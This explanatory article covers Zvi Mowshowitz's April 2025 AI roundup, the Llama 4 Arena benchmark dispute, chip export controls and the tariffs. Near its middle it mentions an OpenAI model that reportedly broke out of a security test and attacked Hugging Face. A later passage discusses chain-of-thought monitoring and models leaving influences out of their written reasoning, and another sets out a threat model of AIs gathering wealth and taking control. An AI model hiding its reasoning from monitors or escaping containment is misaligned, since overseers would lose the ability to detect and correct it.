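# Llama 4, the April 2025 tariffs and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #111: Giving Us Pause"

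## The roundup and the week it covers

*AI #111: Giving Us Pause* is a roundup of one week's news about artificial intelligence, published on 10 April 2025 by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz as part of a weekly series in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. The title plays on President Donald Trump's decision the day before to suspend most of his new tariffs (taxes on imports) for 90 days. The same week, Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 4, a family of AI models that anyone could download, and a dispute over its test results began almost at once. News also emerged that the White House had shelved a plan to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. Mowshowitz covered Llama 4 in a separate post, *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), and opened the roundup with the tariffs and the chips.

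### Mowshowitz and his method

Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally. Justin Gary, a former teammate, says in *Think Like A Game Designer* that Mowshowitz went on to work in game design, sports bookmaking, crypto trading for a hedge fund and quantitative trading at firms like Jane Street. When Patrick McKenzie asked in *Bet on it* how to describe him now, Mowshowitz suggested "rogue journalist about AI".

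Mowshowitz's background as a trader still shows in the newsletter. Its blurb, reprinted in *Jason Collins blog*, describes a mix of "speed premium short term updates" and long-term "world model building". The weekly roundups are the short-term updates, and they come out on schedule. According to the archive of *Don't Worry About the Vase*, number 165 appeared on 23 April 2026, exactly 54 weeks after number 111. Mowshowitz covers large subjects in separate posts. In April 2026 he wrote three about a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and in the week of AI #111 he had already written separately about Llama 4 and about AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario of rapid AI progress.

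The roundup consists largely of quotations from social media posts, news stories and papers, often a paragraph or more long, with Mowshowitz's comments between them. The passage on Nvidia's H20 chip is typical. He begins with the claim that the United States is running out of time to ban the chip's export. He then quotes an expletive from Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who had argued for Trump, and several paragraphs of an NPR story that Michigan Public, a member station, published on its site as *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Next he quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who calls the news far more important in the long run than that day's rise in share prices. Mowshowitz gives his own verdict, "This is utterly insane," only after these quotations.

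The method makes the roundup a good record of what people in AI policy were reading and thinking that week. It is weaker as evidence on a disputed point. Nobody whom Mowshowitz quotes on the H20 defends the sales, and the news itself came from two people whom NPR did not name. On other subjects he gives his opponents more room, and he often marks what he has not checked. He passes on one philosopher's claim to have proved that reliable alignment is impossible, for example, with a note that he has not evaluated it. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.)

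Most of Mowshowitz's commentary starts from a fear that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. In the roundup, he expresses this fear most plainly in his reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had proposed giving AI systems their own goals and money so that they would have something to lose under the law. Mowshowitz replied that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate with one another, gather most of the world's wealth and leave people without control, and he concluded that "we lose everything." He also doubted that the legal system would hold up under such pressure.

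He held the same view sixteen months later. In the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, he rejects the idea that "moderate prudence" will probably be enough. He argues that even a 95 percent chance of successful alignment leaves at least a 5 percent chance of disaster, and that the risk could be higher because obedient superintelligent systems competing for resources on behalf of different owners could still displace humans.

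Mowshowitz generally favours open trade. He writes in the roundup that it is good for people to have wealth and to spend it on goods and services, "including via trade", and he wants Congress to take back its power over tariffs. But he also writes that "the one trade we need to restrict is selling top AI chips to China". This fits his argument elsewhere in the issue that limiting the spread of dangerous AI helps to maintain a lead and avoid a "race to the bottom", in which competitors give up caution for speed. That argument depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, which he does not take for granted. By the 2026 interview, he wanted AI companies to have legal cover for making safety agreements with one another, and then to open the same channels to China.

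### Tariffs, export controls and open weights

A tariff is a tax that importers pay on goods they bring into a country. It is usually a percentage of the goods' value. At 10 percent, an American company that imports $1 million worth of equipment owes the US government $100,000. The company absorbs the cost, passes it on to customers or looks for another supplier.

An export control forbids selling a product abroad, or requires a government licence for the sale, to keep certain parties from getting it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security designs and enforces these rules. Michigan Public explained that regulators have limited which chips Nvidia may sell to China since 2022 because they feared Beijing would use them to strengthen its AI and its military. Nvidia made the H20 in response to those limits, and in early 2025 it was the most powerful AI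 chip the company could still legally sell in China.

A tariff on computing hardware raises costs for American AI developers, who import much of it, while an export control on chips reduces the computing power that Chinese developers can buy. Mowshowitz attacks the tariffs and demands a chip ban in the same section. The two positions are consistent because he expected both to help American AI relative to Chinese AI.

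An AI model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set by training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in requests. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it, subject to the licence. Meta's conditions were fairly heavy. The Llama 4 post lists restrictions on large companies, a requirement to put "Llama" in the title of derived products, an acceptable-use policy, and no licence at all for European companies. Mowshowitz advised Meta to "Be open, or be closed," objecting that Chinese companies and the Chinese government would ignore the terms while American companies obeyed them.

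Hardware also limits who can run Llama 4. Scout, the smaller of the two models Meta released, has 109 billion parameters, too many for even a top consumer graphics card.

### The events of 2 to 15 April 2025

- 2 April: Trump announces a tariff on most imports, with higher rates for listed countries, in *Executive Order 14257* (2025), which the Federal Register printed five days later.
- 3 April: Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues publish AI 2027, a story of how AI could overtake human ability within a few years.
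- 5 April: Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on a Saturday, which Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, calls "plain unfair" for a release of that size.
- By 8 April: Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, issues a statement faulting Meta's reading of its rules, which CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, later quoted.
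- 9 April: Trump suspends the higher country rates for 90 days, except for China, in the White House's *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates to Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025).
- 9 April: NPR reports, in the story that Michigan Public carried, that the White House has put its planned limits on the H20 on hold.
- 10 April: Mowshowitz publishes AI #111.
- 11 April: Trump exempts computers, smartphones and other electronics from the new tariffs, in the White House's *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257*.
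- 15 April: Nvidia discloses, in NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, that H20 exports to China now need a licence.

According to the same filing, the government told Nvidia of the licence rule on 9 April, the day of the NPR report. Mowshowitz wrote the next day and could not have known this.

### The leading models of April 2025

The strongest model on general release that week was probably Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. CSET reported that it held first place on Arena, even after OpenAI released o3 later in the month. Mowshowitz noted that it led the SEAL leaderboards, a separate set of tests, by a wide margin, and that above a low level of quality, Google had the best-scoring model on Arena at every price. Gemini's main rivals were OpenAI's o1 pro and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's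 Grok 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek led among open-weight models with V3 and R1. Mowshowitz thought the best American open-weight model was Google's Gemma 3, ahead of anything from Meta.

These systems were uneven. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who admired Gemini 2.5, asked it to analyse documents on AI policy and got back a recipe for potato bacon soup. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini gave correct solutions 3.3 percent of the time. By December 2026 all of these models are several generations old, and their successors can work for days as teams of agents. An OpenAI model did this when it broke out of a security test and attacked the website Hugging Face. Mowshowitz discussed the incident on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026.

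### What the roundup contains

The roundup has twenty sections, most of which have titles that recur from week to week. Mowshowitz usually leaves government policy until late in an issue, but this time he moved the trade news to the top "again", hoping he would not have to do so in future.

In that first section, Mowshowitz claims that the 90-day pause leaves much of the damage in place, because large tariffs remain and nobody can plan an investment without knowing what will follow them. He expects the trade war to hurt American AI companies by costing them foreign markets, driving allies towards Chinese suppliers, raising costs and making capital harder to find. He thinks the decision to let H20 sales continue is disastrous and could prove to be one of the most important government actions of the week. He adds that the government is neglecting domestic chip production and has dismissed people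 who enforce the export rules.

Mowshowitz says little about Llama 4 in the roundup. He calls both models "deeply disappointing even with my low expectations" and makes his case in his Llama 4 post, where he claims that Meta is no longer among the leading developers and that readers should no longer trust its announcements about its models' abilities.

The next sections cover products, under headings about "mundane utility", Mowshowitz's term for the everyday usefulness of present-day AI. He claims that AI systems built for medical diagnosis now outperform doctors, including doctors who use the AI. He also responds to a startup founder, writing as LC, who had found almost no practical gain from recent models in computer security. Mowshowitz agrees that for some tasks no model had been a big improvement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least until Gemini 2.5, but maintains that models in general are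 clearly improving. He tells those who blamed a chatbot for the tariff formula that the fault would lie with whoever asked it a silly question and never asked what would happen next. He praises Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro but criticizes it for releasing the model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests.

Mowshowitz's main claim about benchmarks is that Arena is no longer a good test. He agrees with Wildeford that because most voters ask questions every leading model can answer well, they choose between answers based on flattery and apparent completeness. He thinks Arena is still somewhat useful to readers who adjust for this.

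The section on jobs is mostly about websites and schools. Mowshowitz thinks Google's AI summaries are taking readers from independent sites, though he finds the effect hard to separate from the failure of old search-engine tricks. In an Anthropic report on students, computer science accounted for 36.8 percent of their conversations with Claude but 5.4 percent of American degrees. He cares more about whether students use AI to learn or to avoid learning, and he doubts that Anthropic's categories can distinguish the two.

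In the section on regulation, Mowshowitz returns to the tariffs and argues more specifically that they will not bring chipmaking home in time, because they tax the materials that new factories need and leave no time to build them. He also opposes OpenAI's plan to move control away from its nonprofit parent, at least on the terms then proposed. On open-weight models, he warns that if someone releases one capable of catastrophic misuse before defences are ready, governments will resort to far more intrusive measures than preventing the release would have required.

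The last section is about whether alignment researchers can catch dangerous plans by reading the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. In a study published by Anthropic, this written reasoning often left out what had influenced the answer. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that hidden reasoning produces better answers, and that training for the best answers would therefore favour it. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, drew a milder conclusion. He argued that the study's questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, but that a model would have to reason at length to carry out a serious deception. Mowshowitz agreed that Greenblatt might be right and suggested that experiments could settle the question.

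## Llama 4 and its Arena score

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. They are the first Llama models to use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. The model must keep all its parameters in memory but uses only a fraction of them, the active parameters, for each token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers send each token to one expert shared by all tokens and to one of 128 others.

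| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Training tokens | Advertised context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | about 40 trillion | 10 million tokens |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | about 22 trillion | 1 million tokens |
| Behemoth (unreleased) | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | over 30 trillion | – |

The token counts for Scout and Maverick come from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of Meta's published figures. A model's context is the amount of text it can take in at once.

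Meta trained Maverick to match both Behemoth's outputs and the training text, a technique called distillation. Meta said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta left the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the comparison, and in the Llama 4 post Mowshowitz complained that Meta had selected both the benchmarks and the models it compared against.

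### The dispute

Meta announced an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. In the same sentence, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which it had not released and which differed from the Maverick available for download.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), reported that many people had found the model on Arena drastically different from the one on other services, even with Meta's recommended settings, before they knew why. He found the explanation in the wording of the announcement and called withholding the model behind Meta's main marketing claim "a major slight" to its community.

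Some people also made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes him as writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the models' uneven quality on outside services that had not yet set them up properly.

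Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles, including the users' questions, both models' answers and the votes. In the accompanying statement, reprinted in Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customized for human preference. Arena promised to test the downloadable version and tighten its rules.

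By 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd. CSET later reported its score as 1271, behind two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V3 (1373) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (1314). Arena took the experimental version off the leaderboard.

### What a gap of 146 points means

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports and games. The method gives each competitor a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. If A and B stand for the two scores, then

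P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. The experimental Maverick scored 1417 and the released one 1271, a gap of 146 points. The experimental version's expected win rate is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−146/400)) ≈ 1/1.43 ≈ 0.70, so about 70 percent of voters who picked a winner should prefer it.

Luck can explain part of such a gap. An Arena score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it contains some error. In best-of-N selection, a company submits many variants in private and publishes only the best score, which tends to be too high by luck. A reader commenting on thezvi, the Substack edition of Mowshowitz's newsletter, guessed that Meta had done this with at least seven models, and researchers later counted 27.

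If all 27 variants were equally good and the error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average. This is because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. More than 120 points of the 146-point gap would remain unexplained. For luck alone to produce the whole gap, the standard deviation would have to be about 73 points, far more than Arena's published error margins imply.

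The experimental version must therefore have been better at winning votes, and the published battles suggest how. The Decoder found its answers consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth in Arena's "style control" ranking, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. That drop was much smaller than the one to 32nd, so length and formatting were probably only part of its appeal. Tone may have mattered too. Lambert called the model's character "juvenile", and Mowshowitz found the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". Mowshowitz saw a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

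### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The count of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside study of Arena from that period. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

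Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this. As an experiment, in March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

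LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the error bars of the identical copies overlap. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, and if those are the usual 95 percent margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the problem remains, because a company that can choose between two such scores will still choose the higher one. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places, but not how much Meta gained.

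Both sides relied on simulations to estimate the size of the effect. The summary of findings in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures conflict, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticized the original simulation for simply drawing scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The later text describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley–Terry model, so the 100-point figure may be left over from the earlier version. Neither figure appears in the paper's NeurIPS 2025 abstract or in the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for the conference, and it is safer not to rely on either.

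Arena's own simulation found a gain from luck of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This implies a typical error of about 5 points, half the figure in the example above. With 27 variants, the gain would then be closer to 10 points than 20. Arena added that this gain fades after release as new votes come in.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena counted only the gain from lucky errors, while the researchers' simulation also let the variants differ in quality. Arena replied that helping a company find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". That defence is reasonable when the company releases the winner, but Meta did not, so the public got no benefit from the selection. New votes also could not correct the score of 1417 in Meta's announcement.

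They also disagreed about whether the testing was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing text had not made this clear. Arena also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick was a prominent exception.

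Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. With no Arena data, the model beat a small Llama model 23.5 percent of the time. With 70 percent Arena data, it won 49.9 percent of the time, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slipped from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena pointed out that a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge are no substitute for its human voters, so the result does not show how many Arena points a company could gain. It does show that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style questions without improving on MMLU.

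Large companies also had more of this data to learn from. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9 percent in its own statistics from late April 2025.

In its reply, Arena also said it would mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score of the one it released would count as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena accepted neither in its reply. Under the rules it described, a company could still test dozens of variants and keep the losing scores private.

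### How good was the released Maverick?

Mowshowitz wrote in the Llama 4 post that he had never seen such a negative reaction to a model release. Much of the evidence for his own harsh verdict came from tests Meta had not chosen. On ARC-AGI-1, which uses visual puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, Maverick scored 4.38 percent and Scout 0.5 percent. Both scored zero on the harder ARC-AGI-2. He also listed poor results on Aider's programming test and on several word games and writing tasks, though Maverick did "relatively okay" on LiveBench, a broader test.

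The results on long texts were the most damaging to Meta's advertising. The website Fiction.live tests whether a model can follow a complicated story, including what each character knows at a given point. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent. Meta had advertised Scout for texts more than eighty times as long. Its announcement supported the claim mainly with "needle in a haystack" tests, which require much less understanding because the model only has to find one planted fact.

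Other observers were kinder. Lambert thought the released Maverick was "quite smart", with a reasonable tone, and suspected that faulty hosting had caused some of the strangest long-text results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its index of seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek V3 at 53. It later accepted answers in the form "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick to 50 and Scout from 36 to 43. Al-Dahle's complaint about early test conditions therefore had some merit, at least for Scout.

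Lambert mainly criticised Meta for building the wrong models for its audience. Researchers and hobbyists usually have limited memory, and a mixture-of-experts model saves computing power but needs more memory. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came in seven sizes, the smallest with half a billion parameters. DeepSeek had released its latest model under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions on use.

One commenter on the Llama 4 post thought that Maverick's performance should not have surprised anyone. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as six operations per active parameter per token. For Maverick this gives 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The commenter put this at half of what DeepSeek V3 used and about a hundredth of what the leading models of the time used. The commenter thought that a very good model trained with so little computation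 would have been a remarkable achievement, and that Meta had only failed to achieve something remarkable. The commenter was more worried that Behemoth, the flagship, would use only about 35 percent more computation than Meta's largest model of the year before.

This explains a good deal, but the estimate leaves out the computation used for Behemoth, Maverick's teacher. The explanation also fits poorly with Scout, which used about 4.1 × 10^24 operations by the same rule, nearly twice as many as Maverick, but did worse. Mowshowitz concluded that size does not make up for a developer's poor execution.

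Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* supports a verdict between the two. The model was a modest improvement on Meta's earlier work and well short of second place. On an index that combines many benchmarks, it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, scoring 132 against 128 for a Meta model from July 2024. It now ranks 160th of 248.

### Three separate charges

Critics accused Meta of tuning a model for Arena's voters, of using different variants for different tests, and of training on test data. The evidence for these charges varies widely.

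Nobody seriously disputes that Meta tuned a chat version of Llama 4 to please people. Meta disclosed that version in its announcement, though not prominently, and Arena confirmed the customization.

The main source on the use of different variants is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a company. He told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests to raise its scores, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported in January 2026. Fortune (2026) later wrote that Meta had admitted to using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

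LeCun's position gives his words weight, but he was not close to the work. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving after disagreements over the company's direction, and he did not specify which models the team had used for which tests. If the team used the experimental Maverick on Arena and the released one everywhere else, his statement would be literally true but would add little to what Arena had made public in April 2025.

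LeCun's quoted remarks do not support the third charge, because choosing a favourable variant for each test is misleading but does not require anyone to have seen the answers. The original accusation was weakly sourced, and Mowshowitz assumed it was probably false, though he thought one comparison of test results looked like cheating. He also pointed out that a developer who trains on 22 trillion tokens has to work hard to keep published test questions out, so contamination can happen through carelessness. Al-Dahle's denial does not rule this out, and the charge remains unproven.

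### Meta after Llama 4

LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. *Life After Llama* reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Meta then recruited researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta never released Behemoth, and Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI models, says the company abandoned it because it performed poorly.

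The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, almost exactly a year after Llama 4. It was closed, although Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from Llama. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark led all competitors on a difficult set of health questions, scoring 42.8 percent to 40.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fortune's report on the launch brought up the Llama 4 scores again.

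Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Lambert had wanted models like these in Llama 4. On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that it runs on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but sets some commercial limits. Meta has kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

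## The tariffs and AI hardware

Mowshowitz wrote about the tariffs when they were near their worst for AI hardware. On 10 April 2025, an American importer owed 10 percent on a server from Taiwan and 145 percent on one from China. A day later, Trump exempted servers from most of these tariffs and ordered refunds.

### From 2 to 11 April 2025

Trump based the tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents powers over foreign commerce in a declared emergency. His order of 2 April, *Regulating Imports with a Reciprocal Tariff to Rectify Trade Practices* (White House, 2025), put a 10 percent duty on most imports from 5 April and set higher rates from 9 April for countries named in its annexes. The annexes in the Federal Register (2025) list rates of 32 percent for Taiwan, 34 percent for China, 25 percent for South Korea and 20 percent for the European Union.

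The higher rates lasted one day before the White House suspended them, from 10 April until 9 July, for every country except China. Importers paid 10 percent instead. After China retaliated, the US raised its rate on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent on 9 April and 125 percent on 10 April. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) point out in *Tariff Armageddon* that some analysts took 125 percent as the total. A separate 20 percent tariff had applied to Chinese goods since February, so the total was 145 percent.

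The order of 2 April exempted "semiconductors". On 11 April the White House issued a list of the goods this word covered, much longer than the one in the original annex. It made the new list retroactive to 5 April and told customs to refund duties already collected on those goods.

### Which hardware was exempt

The duty on an import depends on its customs code, and AI hardware falls under several codes. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, usually enter the United States on boards or inside servers, which have different codes from bare chips.

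| Code | Goods | Under the 2 April order | After 11 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8541, 8542 | Bare chips, including processors and memory | Exempt | Exempt |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts, including graphics cards and boards for Nvidia's GB200 | Taxed | Exempt |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units, including Nvidia's HGX server boards | Taxed | Exempt |
| 8471.50 | Assembled servers | Taxed | Exempt |
| 8486 | Machines for making chips | Taxed | Exempt |

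Companies could avoid the tax through Mexico even before 11 April. The order left Mexico and Canada under earlier rules, which exempted goods that counted as North American under the USMCA trade agreement and charged 25 percent on most others. A server full of Taiwanese chips could still qualify because, as Patel and colleagues found, the agreement treats goods under tariff codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 as North American wherever they originate. A company could therefore ship Taiwanese boards to Mexico, assemble the server there and bring it into the United States duty-free.

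The next table applies these rules to a hypothetical $300,000 server that was not already in transit when a new rate took effect. It excludes duties imposed before 2025.

| Date of import | From Taiwan | From China | From Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 April | 10%: $30,000 | 30%: $90,000 | nothing |
| 9 April | 32%: $96,000 | 104%: $312,000 | nothing |
| From 10 April | 10%: $30,000 | 145%: $435,000 | nothing |
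| After the exemption | nothing | 20%: $60,000 | nothing |

The exemption applied retroactively from 5 April, so an importer who had paid the $96,000 could reclaim all of it. The importer of the Chinese server still owed $60,000, because the exemption did not cover the February tariff.

In the roundup, Mowshowitz passes on a claim that about 60 percent of Nvidia's GPUs would have been exempt from the new tariffs. He names no source and remarks that this would make the tariffs "60% less disastrous on that particular point". The figure probably comes from a note by the investment research firm Bernstein Research, which CRN reported that week in *Nvidia’s Mexico-Made AI Servers Likely Exempt From US Tariffs*. Bernstein found that roughly 60 percent of US imports of AI servers came from Mexico and about 30 percent from Taiwan, and thought this was "probably representative" of Nvidia.

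That estimate is for servers, and the share for GPUs may have been lower. Patel and colleagues put Mexico's share of all finished servers at about two-thirds but suspected that Taiwan supplied more of those with GPUs. Taiwan also dominated imports of separate boards and parts. But the exempt share could have grown quickly, because Nvidia's suppliers already had factories in Mexico and Foxconn was building another there for $900 million.

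### The formula behind the country rates

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade negotiations, explained its method in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. It looked for the tariff on each country that would cut American imports by exactly the size of the trade deficit in goods. Let m stand for imports from the country and x for exports to it. A tariff of rate t raises import prices by φ × t, where φ is the share of the tariff that reaches those prices. Imports then fall by a fraction ε × φ × t, where ε measures how strongly buyers react to price. Setting the fall in imports equal to the deficit gives

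t = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

USTR chose 4 for ε and 0.25 for φ. Their product is 1, so the rate is the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s ‘Reciprocal’ Tariff Formula Is All About Trade Deficits* (2025) reported, and charged every country at least 10 percent.

Taiwan's 32 percent tariff rate can be reproduced from official figures. USTR's *Taiwan* puts total US goods trade with Taiwan in 2024 at $158.8 billion, including $42.5 billion in US exports. Imports were therefore $116.3 billion and the deficit was $73.8 billion. Dividing the deficit by imports gives 63.5 percent, and half of that is 31.7 percent, which rounds to 32.

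AI hardware probably helped raise this rate, because the formula produced a higher tariff the more servers American companies bought from Taiwan. Taiwan's surplus with the United States grew by 54.6 percent in 2024, according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan becomes seventh-largest US trade partner* (2025). Patel and colleagues report that American imports of data processing machines and related equipment rose by 73 percent that year to $127 billion, mostly from Mexico and Taiwan.

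Economists objected to the numbers as well as to the idea. AEI's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* argues that an error in the value of φ inflated the results fourfold. USTR defines φ as the effect of a tariff on import prices but supports its value of 0.25 with a study of retail prices, which react much less. If φ were 1, Taiwan's figure would fall from 63.5 to about 16 percent, and half of that is below the 10 percent minimum. USTR's choice of ε, by contrast, lowered the rates. It cited recent evidence for a long-run value near 2, which would have doubled every rate, but used 4 "to be conservative".

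Yotov (2026) and two co-authors at the World Bank recalculated the tariffs with the aim of balancing trade, using separate estimates of how buyers react for different products and trading partners. Their rates were well below those of April 2025 for most countries and would have done less economic damage.

The formula was so simple that some people suspected officials had got it from a chatbot. Mowshowitz attributes this view to the economics writer Noah Smith and the entrepreneur Danielle Fong, who treated the tariffs as a ChatGPT hallucination. He replies that even if a chatbot did produce the formula, it was a silly answer to a silly question, not a hallucination. He also quotes a half-joking suggestion that the plan might be the first effective malicious act by an unaligned AI. He rejects this too, conceding only that the AI might have failed to "scream how stupid the whole idea was".

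The suspicion that a chatbot produced the formula remains unproven. Anyone who asks what tariff would close a deficit, and ignores exchange rates and knock-on effects as USTR did, can arrive at the same ratio without one. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the formula on television the next morning, he pointed to the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, as its source, according to Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025). Mowshowitz's answer holds whoever wrote the formula, because the officials who adopted it were responsible for asking what it would do.

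### The arguments for and against

The administration justified the tariffs on the grounds of manufacturing and defence. In the order of 2 April, the White House declared an emergency over a goods deficit that had reached $1.2 trillion in 2024. It blamed much of the deficit on other countries, which it said charged higher tariffs (17 percent on average in India, against 3.3 percent in the United States), used regulations to keep American goods out and held down their own people's consumption. As a result, it argued, the United States had lost about 5 million manufacturing jobs since 1997 and its military depended on foreign suppliers. It said tariffs would bring production home and give other governments a reason to negotiate. A week later, the White House reported that more than 75 trading partners had come forward to negotiate.

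The security argument is strong for AI hardware, because a war over Taiwan could cut off most of Nvidia's supply. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, although critical of the tariffs, wrote in his 13 April newsletter that it is rational to want a high-tech manufacturing base in case of war with China (Evans, 2025).

The critics in the roundup argue that the tariffs would work against that goal. Mowshowitz takes the objections about taxed inputs, uncertainty and building time from the investor Gavin Baker, and warns that the AI race "could well be over" before America can supply its own chips at scale.

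The 11 April exemption reduced the tax on inputs by removing the duty on chipmaking machines. The day before, Patel and colleagues had calculated that such equipment would cost American chip plants 15 percent more. But the exemption added to the uncertainty. Trump soon denied that it was an exception, and Evans concluded that a government that wants companies to invest for five to ten years cannot "change the plan every week". Evans also found it odd to exempt high technology while taxing textiles if the country wanted to make high technology.

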